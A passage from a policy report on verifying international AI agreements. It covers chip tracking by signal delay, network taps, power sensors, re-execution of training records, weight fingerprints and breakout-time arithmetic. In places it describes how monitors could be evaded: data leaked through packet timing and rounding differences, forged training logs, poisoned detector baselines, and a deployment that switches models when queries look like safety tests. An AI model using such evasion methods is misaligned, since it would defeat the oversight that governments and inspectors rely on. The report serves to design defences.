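Light travels through ordinary optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server. It is usually much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond spent signing adds 100 km to the calculated maximum. Radio links and some newer fibers carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 km.

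Timing a chip's replies to a server can show that the chip is near the server, but not that it is far away, because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A chip that takes 60 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore might be in Beijing, or it might be next door to the server on a slow connection. Regulators can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, but if even that is slow, it is only a reason to investigate.

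This is often enough for export controls. China's island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in China, even with the cautious figure. The method is less useful near China's borders. Taipei is only about 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a chip would have to answer a server there in under two milliseconds to show that it is outside China. MIRI suggests using several servers, which narrows the area further because the chip must be within range of every server it answers quickly.

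GPS is more precise than signal delay, but its signals often cannot get through data center walls, and an owner can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research institute IAPS, describes signal delay as precise enough for export controls and recommends combining it with a central register of chips.

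CSET's researchers compared signal delay with other methods, including GPS, video inspections, mailing chips in for examination and inventory software. They judged that only signal delay and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any of them. They still recommend some inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. The comparison was about catching smugglers, and a government determined to cheat on a treaty could spend far more on defeating the system.

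Signal delay also requires the chip to be connected to a network. That would conflict with the strictest proposals for protecting model weights, which keep the weights on machines with no outside connection. Inspectors would have to count the chips in those machines in person.

#### The key that identifies a chip

A quick reply shows only that something holding the chip's secret key is near the server. If a smuggler extracted the key, they could take the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer in its place. Without the key, they would have to forward each question to the chip in China, and the added delay would reveal that the chip was not in Singapore.

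The threat from key extraction depends on how hard it is to do. If it takes weeks of laboratory work per chip, or destroys the chip, it is not worthwhile for a smuggler who wants thousands of chips. If one flaw exposes the keys of every chip in a product line, it could defeat the verification system. MIRI warns that the security of current chips is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a key, so a chip's signed statement about its location is weaker evidence when a major state holds the chip than when a criminal does.

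In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by differences in their hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests. Before inspectors could rely on it, it would have to distinguish millions of chips, even as they aged.

### The search for undeclared sites

Seals and signal delay work only on chips that inspectors know about. To find other chips, inspectors have to look for the buildings that house them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* uses an arms control term, "national technical means", for methods that need little or no access from the country under suspicion. These include satellite images of cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images, which can show the heat a large site releases.

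It is hard to tell a secret data center from other buildings that use a lot of power. The New Carlisle site has about 1.6 kilowatts of power capacity per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a secret site with 100,000 chips would need 160 megawatts, which is hard to hide, though the owner could disguise it by building next to a steelworks or releasing the heat into a river. If the owner split the chips among 100 buildings, each would need only 1.6 megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized factory. A cluster of 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, needs about 25 kilowatts, and satellites are unlikely to find it.

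Electricity companies' records could show a building that uses far more power than its stated purpose requires. But a government that is cheating may control those records, and a site with its own generator may not appear in them. Suppliers of transformers, cooling systems and network equipment have their own records, some of them abroad. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages or recruit someone who works at the site.

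Employees may come forward without being recruited. A secret site with 100,000 chips would need many builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them could reveal it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. In the United States, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward people who report breaches of export controls and protect them from retaliation (congress.wiki, 2026). The Senate passed it unanimously on May 20, 2026 (Bill Sponsor, 2026). Employees in an authoritarian country would take a far greater risk, so an agreement would have to offer them a safe way to speak to inspectors, and perhaps a way out of the country.

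Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers but expect tracking chips to be more reliable. They note that secret data centers may be hard to detect and that better distributed training methods will let many sites train a model together. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate, and they come from a few suppliers that inspectors can watch.

The argument is convincing for chips made after tracking begins. It is weaker for older chips that smugglers or governments have already hidden, because those chips left the factories years ago, before tracking began. To find them, inspectors have to rely on satellites, intelligence and informers.

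### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the bill that would do most to put chip tracking into American law, but accounts differ on whether it would require location technology. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the bill would introduce "geotracking requirements". ZDNet Korea (2026) reported in March that the version a House committee had just approved 42 to 0 would not force companies to install tracking or remote shut-off.

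The bill has changed since its introduction. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described the original as requiring chip makers to include technology that verifies location. An August 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) still called for a mechanism "that permits location verification".

The latest full text is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in June. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips sent abroad, so that officials could reliably verify whether anyone had diverted them to China or another country of concern. The mechanism could be any of the following:

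- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular confirmation by an American company, or another that officials consider reliable, that it can account for all the chips (the bill calls this an "attestation", but here it comes from a company and not from a chip)
- location by signal delay, using secure software or firmware
- another method that gives officials significant confidence

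Commerce could therefore require chips to be located by signal delay, but would not have to. The text also says it does not direct the department to require a "kill switch", a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, or a location system that needs physical changes to the hardware.

The department would have one year after enactment to issue a final rule and two years after enactment to assess possible improvements. It would then have up to two more years to require them. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be mandatory until the end of 2030. Rehman notes that the original version set the first deadline at 180 days, and objects that the text requires "periodic" rather than random audits. Rehman has no legal training, but both criticisms follow from the plain wording.

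The June text also weakened a reporting duty. The March version that Rehman quotes would have made companies report chips that failed verification or showed signs of tampering, but under the June text the final rule "may" include this duty and doesn't have to. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

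The bill would help to catch smugglers, but it would not provide the records of how many chips exist and where they are that an international agreement needs. It would not apply to chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. The requirement applies when a chip is exported or transferred abroad, so it would probably also miss chips already in other countries that stay with the same owner. A register of exported chips, with their locations and users, would be optional.

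The final wording may still differ. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, notes that the defense bill the House passed had no chip restrictions like those proposed in the Senate. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the act changed little before congressional leaders cleared it for the final defense bill in December. She writes that it requires "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which fits the June text.

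#### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that prototypes already worked on H100s and that Nvidia had called location software "technically feasible to develop". It also argued that the industry had set an impossible condition by opposing deployment until someone had tested the technology globally.

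Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and former physicist who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia was less doubtful in private. According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Nvidia's representatives reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond to requests for comment.

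Nvidia's later actions support his account. Just before congressional questioning about its export controls, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the software verifies the identity and location of chips for US government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties.

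The software can evidently track honest customers, but it is less clear whether a smuggler could fool it. Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that hackers who found a flaw in a tracking mechanism could locate chips in sensitive American and allied systems, or even disable them. The June text tries to address this risk. It does not direct officials to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security, but officials cannot rule out a flaw they don't know about. Tech Policy Press objects that officials can't tell from a chip's location who is using it, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with links to China. Location checks miss this problem, but they still make it harder to smuggle chips into China itself.

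### G42's tracking plan

Some foreign companies may accept tracking voluntarily in exchange for better access to chips. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with permission to buy Nvidia's most powerful chips, announced plans to build an "assurance framework" for its American hardware. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that the framework would use cryptographic tracking and checks on who was using the chips (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Helberg said that it could give American officials "total transparency" about whether anyone was gaining improper access to G42's clusters.

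That is a large claim, since G42 had only announced that it planned to build the system. But the plan covers users as well as locations, and in that respect it goes further than the Chip Security Act. G42 also has a strong reason to cooperate, because the US government can deny it future chips.

### Chinese worries about hidden access

China has no such incentive, and its government suspects that American tracking features could give the United States hidden access to Chinese computers. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

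Proposals in Congress make the Chinese suspicion understandable. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export license. He now intends to introduce stricter legislation in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, with the license verified before the chip could connect. That would let American officials switch off hardware in other countries, which measuring signal delay alone would not.

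Locating a chip by signal delay requires only a small program that signs a number and sends it back. But if an American company writes that program and can update it remotely, China cannot easily confirm that it does nothing else. American officials would have the same objection to Chinese software running in American data centers. An agreement between the two countries would therefore have to rely at first on inspectors counting chips, or use a device that engineers from both sides designed and examined together. Such a device would take time to develop, which supports the argument in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) that investing in verification now could make later agreements politically possible.

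## Verifying what chips are used for and which models exist

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing whether it is running a model for customers or training one that an agreement forbids.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on interviews with 18 experts, gives the most detailed plan for verifying what chips are used for. The plan covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Operators would report in confidence which models, data and code they had used, and inspectors would check four things. Suppose a company says it spent March training a weather model.

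- **Is the report true?** The company may have trained a weapons model instead.
- **Does the work meet the rules?** The report may be honest, but the weather model may exceed a size limit.
- **Did the data center do anything else?** The company may have trained a second model on chips it reported as idle.
- **Are there other data centers?** The company may have trained the second model at a secret site, which inspectors would have to find by tracking chips and searching for buildings.

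A violator will target whichever of these checks is weakest. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation with each of three checks and a 30% chance with the fourth, a careful violator faces about a 30% risk of being caught.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. A fully developed layer could in principle support all four checks by itself, but each has its own weakness.

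| Layer | What it could catch alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Any difference between the reported work and the code and data a chip actually ran | An owner who breaks the chip's security can forge its records |
| Network taps, which copy data passing between machines | Undeclared work shared among many machines | Work inside a single machine or rack may never cross a tap |
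| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running declared work | Invented results, and chips busier than the declared work explains | Small jobs fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation known to an employee who is willing to report it | A violator can limit who knows |
| Interviews with staff | Cover stories that employees cannot keep consistent | Some people lie well |
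| National intelligence | Secret sites and orders, without the suspected state's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The last three layers rely on people and need little new technology. Large AI projects employ many possible informants. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Informants also make the technical layers harder to defeat, because a state that wants to tamper with chips needs engineers, who could inform on it. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small group under surveillance, and that group can shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

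Baker and colleagues think the people-based layers could provide some assurance at short notice. They expect violators to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The main way to check whether a report is true is to repeat part of the work and compare the results, which takes four steps.

1. **The operator commits to its records.** During training, it saves the code, the data and regular snapshots of the weights. For a service, it saves the questions and answers. It then calculates a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each record and gives the hashes to the inspectors. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The inspectors therefore learn almost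 nothing about the contents, but the operator can no longer alter them.
2. **The inspectors choose records at random.** They do this after the operator has committed, so the operator cannot prepare the right ones.
3. **A data center that both sides trust repeats the work.** Its computers confirm that the records match their hashes. To check training, they load one snapshot, apply the recorded data and compare the result with the next snapshot.
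4. **Only the verdict leaves the building.** The weights and data stay inside.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar system, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. AFTUNE saves the values that pass between blocks of the model, commits to their hashes and repeats selected parts of the calculation on protected hardware. It was built to catch a dishonest company, but a state would be a much more capable opponent.

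#### How many records to check

Checking records follows the same arithmetic as checking serial numbers. If 1% of the records are false, the chance that 300 random ones are all honest is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors catch the cheat about 95% of the time. The general formula is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number checked)

The total number of records hardly matters. Three hundred checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million.

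The trusted data center can therefore be fairly small. If an operator divides a training run of 10^26 operations into 100,000 equal segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3×10^23 operations, or 0.3% of the original run. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s could do that in about 12 days.

Sampling is much less effective against cheating that requires only a few false records. An operator could join the records of two different training runs, so that only the segment at the join is false. If one segment in 100,000 is false, checking 300 gives a 0.3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues suggest also running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

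#### Fake records that pass

An operator could also invent a training record that reproduces perfectly. For instance, it could submit "training code" that copies finished weights out of a file disguised as training data. The trusted data center would run the code and get exactly the weights the operator reported, although no training had taken place.

Inspectors can make this harder by requiring the operator to start from random weights and use the data in a random order it can't choose. They can also check that each snapshot has memorized its most recent training data, as real models do, and that the code has the structure of ordinary training. Limited experiments support some of these defenses, but Baker and colleagues warn that new attacks may defeat them. A random data order also doesn't suit methods in which the model generates its own data during training.

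Honest records can also fail inspection, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Inspectors can allow for small differences, or require software that always adds in the same order. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek published such software for a large production model in 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed.

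#### The data center that both sides trust

The inspectors would supply and guard the computers so that they could rely on the results, while the operator would guard the building's exits and cables so that only the agreed verdict left the building.

Both sides also have to trust the chips. Inspectors can most easily repeat a computation exactly on the same kind of chip, but that chip may come from the country under inspection and contain hidden functions. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip on other hardware costs about 10,000 times as much, which rules it out for all but tiny samples. Inspectors could instead convert the operator's code to run on their own chips and accept results that match only approximately.

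The trusted data center could also check whether the work meets the rules. Inspectors can calculate the size of a training run from the number of weights and the amount of data. Testing for dangerous abilities takes more judgment. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI agents as examiners because operators could wipe the agents' memories afterward. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features built into chips.

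Inspectors can confirm the work an operator reports by re-running it, but the operator can leave a forbidden job out of its records. To find such a job, inspectors need their own evidence of what the chips were doing.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Inspectors could put taps where a data center connects to the outside world, or on the links between machines inside it.

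Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for the outer connection. It hashes all traffic in both directions and sends the hashes to inspectors, who can later demand the data behind any of them. The operator must then explain any data that it cannot produce or that does not fit its declared work.

An operator could still hide messages in the labels attached to each data packet, or in the packets' timing. The device therefore overwrites the free parts of the labels with random numbers and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. To generate the random numbers, the device combines two secret numbers, one supplied by each side before seeing the other's, so neither side controls them. Optical splitters also give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so it can confirm that they get only hashes. This means the two sides don't have to agree on a processor they both trust.

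The device is meant to keep the results of forbidden work from leaving the building, but it cannot stop the work itself, and one large leak remains. If inspectors allow for rounding differences when they re-run a model's answers, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits of data in each word fragment. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 fragments a second, could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls all the answers. Software that removes the rounding differences would shrink the leak. Inspectors would also have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a drive.

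Taps on the links between machines could directly reveal forbidden training, because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data. But a link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so the taps could keep only random samples. Those samples would be useless if the traffic were encrypted and the operator withheld the keys.

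In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data center's outer connection would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center, and optical taps inside it roughly 0.2–1.5%. For a $35 billion site, that is less than $3.5 million for the outer taps and $70–525 million for the inner ones. Copper cables, which carry much of the traffic within racks, are harder to tap, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture the equipment.

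If inspectors tap only the links between racks, they cannot see work that stays inside one rack. The 72 chips in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks have the computing power of about 180 H100s. Such a rack could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in a little over five months. Performing 10^26 operations would take it more than 40 years.

Most of the parts for these taps already exist. For example, Germany's stock exchange uses related equipment to record trades. The complete device for the outer connection existed only as a design in June 2026, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

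### Power and current sensors

A sensor on a chip's power supply is simpler than a tap and reveals less about the operator's work. But inspectors cannot convert its power readings directly into a number of operations. A chip may run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, depending on the job, and its power draw also depends on temperature, the number format and how often the chip fetches data from memory.

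*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work ran. An operator could report a long, legal training run that never took place and spend the same electricity on a forbidden one. Re-running tests whether the declared work is real, and sensors complement it by testing whether that work accounts for all the chip's activity.

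Inspectors could also record the sensor readings that permitted work produces and investigate any that differ. In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200. A probe around the chip's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of electric current, and a program learned the patterns of an idle chip and of inference without being given any examples of training.

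Kimpson then tried to hide training in five ways, including alternating it with inference and running both at once. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training. When it monitored the current continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

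Earlier detectors, which learned from examples of both training and inference, did worse when an operator disguised a workload in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson cites one that fell from 98% accuracy to a detection rate of 43%, and another that fell to between 48% and 88% before a second test restored its performance.

Learning from permitted work has its own vulnerability, because the inspectors have to record that work on the operator's chip, and the operator could add hidden training to the recordings. Kimpson used about 28 minutes of recordings to set the alarm's threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to them made the program miss one kind of hidden training completely, without causing extra false alarms that would have warned the inspectors.

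The results are encouraging, but the test was limited. The model had 168 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than a trillion-weight model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool the detector. False alarms would also be a problem at full scale. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time, as they would during a large training run.

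The acceptable margin of error depends on the rule being enforced. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and sensors leave 5% of their activity unexplained. That equals the full-time work of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 operations in six days but would need about 19 months for 10^26. Sensors are therefore better suited to enforcing a high limit on training compute than a low one.

### Attestation by the chips

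The most direct evidence of what a chip is doing would come from the chip itself, through attestation. Attestation relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software would record which code, data and model the chip used and sign the record with a secret key stored in the hardware. A related feature, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted so that even the chip's owner cannot read it. Inspectors could use this feature to test a model without seeing its weights.

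Nvidia has offered a version of confidential computing since the H100. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), using it to enforce rules on AI still requires research and development. The paper cites earlier work that found the feature could not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, such as frontier training, although Nvidia had suggested adding this support in its next generation of chips.

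The greater doubt is whether any chip can protect secret data from a state that owns it. Researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. A state could do far more, such as opening the chips in a laboratory or pressuring a domestic manufacturer to build in a weakness.

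Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but flaws in the circuits require replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. China and the United States would also have to trust each other's hardware, which raises the same suspicions as location tracking. Attestation could work well between a company and a friendly regulator, but rival powers should not rely on it alone.

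### Fingerprints of model weights

Inspectors can also use a hash to identify a model. If a developer submits a weights file for safety tests, the testers calculate its hash. When the developer later deploys a model, inspectors check that the weights file on its servers has the same hash, which shows that the two files are identical.

Inspectors also have to confirm that the servers are using the tested weights. They can pick random answers the service has given, run the same questions through the tested weights in the trusted data center, and compare the results. This would expose a developer that kept the tested weights on its servers but answered customers with another model. Inspectors would also need the surrounding software, because a developer could write code that switches to a safer model whenever a question looks like a safety test.

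A hash is much less useful for finding a model that someone is hiding. Changing a single weight slightly gives the file a new hash but leaves the model's behavior almost unchanged. An encrypted file looks like random data, so even inspectors holding the drive may not be able to tell that it contains a model.

### Proof of erasure

If an agreement requires a state to delete a model, inspectors can verify that a particular device no longer holds it. They send the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then ask for the data back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room for anything else. Baker and colleagues sketch a check like this for a cluster's memory, using network taps to send the data.

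Filling the 640 gigabytes of on-chip memory in a server with eight H100s takes about nine minutes over a 10-gigabit link. If the server's drives hold 30 terabytes, filling them over the same link takes nearly seven hours. Inspectors can exclude a large model without filling every byte. If less than one terabyte remains free in total, a one-terabyte file cannot fit, although a smaller or compressed version might.

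The method works only if inspectors know how much storage the device has, because a hidden drive could hold the weights throughout the test. They must also cut the device off from other machines, or it could store the random data elsewhere and retrieve it when inspectors ask for it. With those precautions, the test gives strong proof that the device doesn't hold the weights at that moment, but the owner may have copied them to another device earlier.

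### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Model weights cannot be accounted for the way chips can, because no production record shows how many copies exist, and a copy on an unplugged drive uses no electricity that would reveal it.

Suppose inspectors want to know whether a state has kept a secret copy of a model it promised to delete. They wipe and test every declared device, and all of them pass. The effect on their suspicion is:

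odds of a copy afterward = odds before × (chance of this result if a secret copy exists ÷ chance of this result if none exists)

If any secret copy would be on an undeclared drive, the declared devices will pass whether or not a copy exists. The chance of passing is the same in both cases, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. Inspectors who thought a secret copy was 50% likely before the tests should still think so afterward. Testing more devices helps only if one of them might have held the copy, and no government can search every drive in another country.

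A defector might reveal a copy, or inspectors might find one by luck, and a single copy is enough to prove a violation. If years pass and no informant comes forward, it becomes somewhat less likely that a copy exists, but no search can produce direct evidence that there isn't one.

In theory, inspectors could avoid the problem by sealing a data center before a model's training begins and monitoring everything that leaves until the model is deleted. They would have to block every way of smuggling the model out, including on drives carried in pockets and as data hidden in the model's answers. A model that serves the public would be very hard to contain. This method also wouldn't work for models that already exist outside a sealed data center.

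#### Rules that fail and rules that remain

Compliance with most rules about possessing model weights cannot be verified. A treaty can order states to delete a dangerous model, return stolen weights or keep only a set number of copies, but nobody can confirm that they have obeyed. A developer also cannot prove that nobody else has a usable copy of its weights.

Limits on training remain workable because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, which gives inspectors records to sample and activity to measure. But these limits can only stop a state from training new models and do nothing about any it has already trained secretly.

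Limits on large-scale use are also workable. A service that handles a million conversations at once needs a large cluster, and inspectors can compare samples of its answers with those of an approved model. A treaty could therefore ban large data centers from running a model instead of banning states from possessing it.

Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to monitor thousands of chips, but just 13 H100s can hold a one-terabyte model. A state that secretly kept a banned model could therefore still use it on a small scale, such as to plan a cyberattack. If a single use of a model would be disastrous, governments need to prevent its training, because they cannot rely on finding the model later.

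### How long the verification system would take to build

In a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and coauthors assessed whether states could verify several kinds of agreement immediately, and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
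| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One version of the system for data centers would need single-purpose monitoring devices at each site and one data center that both sides had checked. Harack and coauthors think this could be ready within a few years without speculative technology. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that militaries will use AI for secret work that a treaty would still have to cover. Weapons rate poorly in the table because they move around and states will not let rivals examine them closely.

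At the rate of algorithmic progress that Egan reports, an ability that takes 10^26 operations would take about 5.5×10^23 five years later, so a verification system designed around the first figure would miss it. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot suppress a particular ability forever. They want it to cover the newest models, which would give governments time to prepare defenses before others catch up.

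The serious effort has not clearly begun, either. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for related hardware. A one-gigawatt data center costs several thousand times as much.

Some larger tests started in 2026. The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, says it is building a pilot system that uses network taps and re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and that it is also working on memory wiping. The startup Lucid Computing has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo sells its engineering skills in this field, so its optimism deserves some caution. The team attacking Lucid's equipment may provide more useful evidence,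 since it can study a monitoring system and adapt its methods, as a state would.

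## How much verification is enough, and what inspections give away

None of the methods for checking chips, training runs or weights gives certainty, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In arms control, verification is adequate if it would reveal any violation large enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond, even if it misses smaller ones. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the response must also deny the violator the benefit of the violation.

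The AI violations that matter are those that produce dangerous systems, and danger is hard to measure. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They use limits on training compute instead because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support such a rule.

### Significant quantities and timely detection

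The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has put numbers on both parts of the standard. A "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Timely detection means discovering the loss of that much material in about the time a state would need to make the bomb. The agency aims to do this within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It allows three months for spent reactor fuel, because a state would first have to extract the plutonium, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

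These numbers are compromises. Critics argue that a skilled designer needs much less than 8 kg of plutonium for a bomb. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, well under the one-month detection goal. Governments have still relied on the system for decades.

For AI chips, a significant quantity would be the number that could finish a forbidden training run before other states could respond. At 40% of peak speed, about 8,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in a year, and about 32,500 can do it in 90 days. Unlike the agency's figures, these numbers would fall as algorithms improve. At the rate Egan reports, the number needed for a one-year run would drop from 8,000 to 1,000 after two years.

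### Breakout time for a training run

Breakout time is how long a party needs, after it starts to break an agreement, to gain the forbidden capability. For a training run:

breakout time = operations still needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 performs up to 9.89×10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% use, 100,000 of them deliver about 4×10^19 operations per second, so they reach 10^26 operations in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A cheater can shorten that time in several ways.

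| Situation | Operations still needed | H100s | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from nothing | 10^26 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Starts from saved weights that are 90% trained | 10^25 | 100,000 | 3 days |
| Has seven times as many chips | 10^26 | 700,000 | 4 days |
| Has algorithms that are two years better | 1.25×10^25 | 100,000 | 4 days |
| Has both more chips and better algorithms | 1.25×10^25 | 700,000 | 13 hours |

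The shortest breakout times are optimistic for a cheater. Training steps must run in sequence, so using seven times as many chips does not make a run quite seven times as fast. Machines also fail, and developers usually spend further weeks on post-training. Still, one existing site, New Carlisle, has an estimated capacity of 700,000 H100-equivalents, so a breakout time of a week or two is realistic for the largest owners.

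Saved weights are the hardest problem, and their nuclear counterpart is a stock of low-enriched uranium. Enriching uranium to the few percent that most power reactors use takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a state with a large stock of reactor fuel has a head start. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran cut the country's stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg and its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. American officials estimated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

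An AI agreement could copy the second measure more easily than the first. Inspectors could watch Iran ship its uranium abroad, but they cannot confirm that a state has deleted every copy of a half-trained model. An agreement could instead limit training to well below the level governments consider dangerous. If permitted runs stopped at 10^25 operations and the danger began at 10^26, a state that had secretly kept the weights would still have 90% of the computation left to do.

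Reducing the number of available chips would be expensive, because most of them serve paying customers. Governments could instead ban the fast links between racks that large training runs need from data centers that only run finished models. An operator that wanted to train on those chips would have to rewire the building first, which would take time and attract attention.

### How often inspectors would have to look

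An agreement also has to define when a violation begins. If it only banned runs above 10^26 operations, an operator could comply until the model was nearly finished, and inspectors would have no breach to report before then. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an August article on the national security site War on the Rocks, describes a reference agreement that avoids this problem. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and an undeclared or unmonitored run of that size would be illegal.

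Daley's agreement does not limit how capable the models become. It gives each side warning of what the other is training, so he thinks it is most plausible when neither side is confident that a temporary lead would last. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records from laboratories, cloud companies and cluster operators with lists of their chips, and request access to a site if it found a discrepancy.

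The threshold for declaring a run should be well below the level that worries the other side. Otherwise, an operator caught partway through an undeclared run could claim it had planned to stop before reaching that level. With a threshold of 10^25, an undeclared run on the cluster of 100,000 H100s would be in breach after three days, 26 days before it reached 10^26.

Inspectors cannot use all of that time, because someone has to analyze the evidence and governments have to act:

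longest safe interval between checks = time from breach to capability − time to analyze − time to respond

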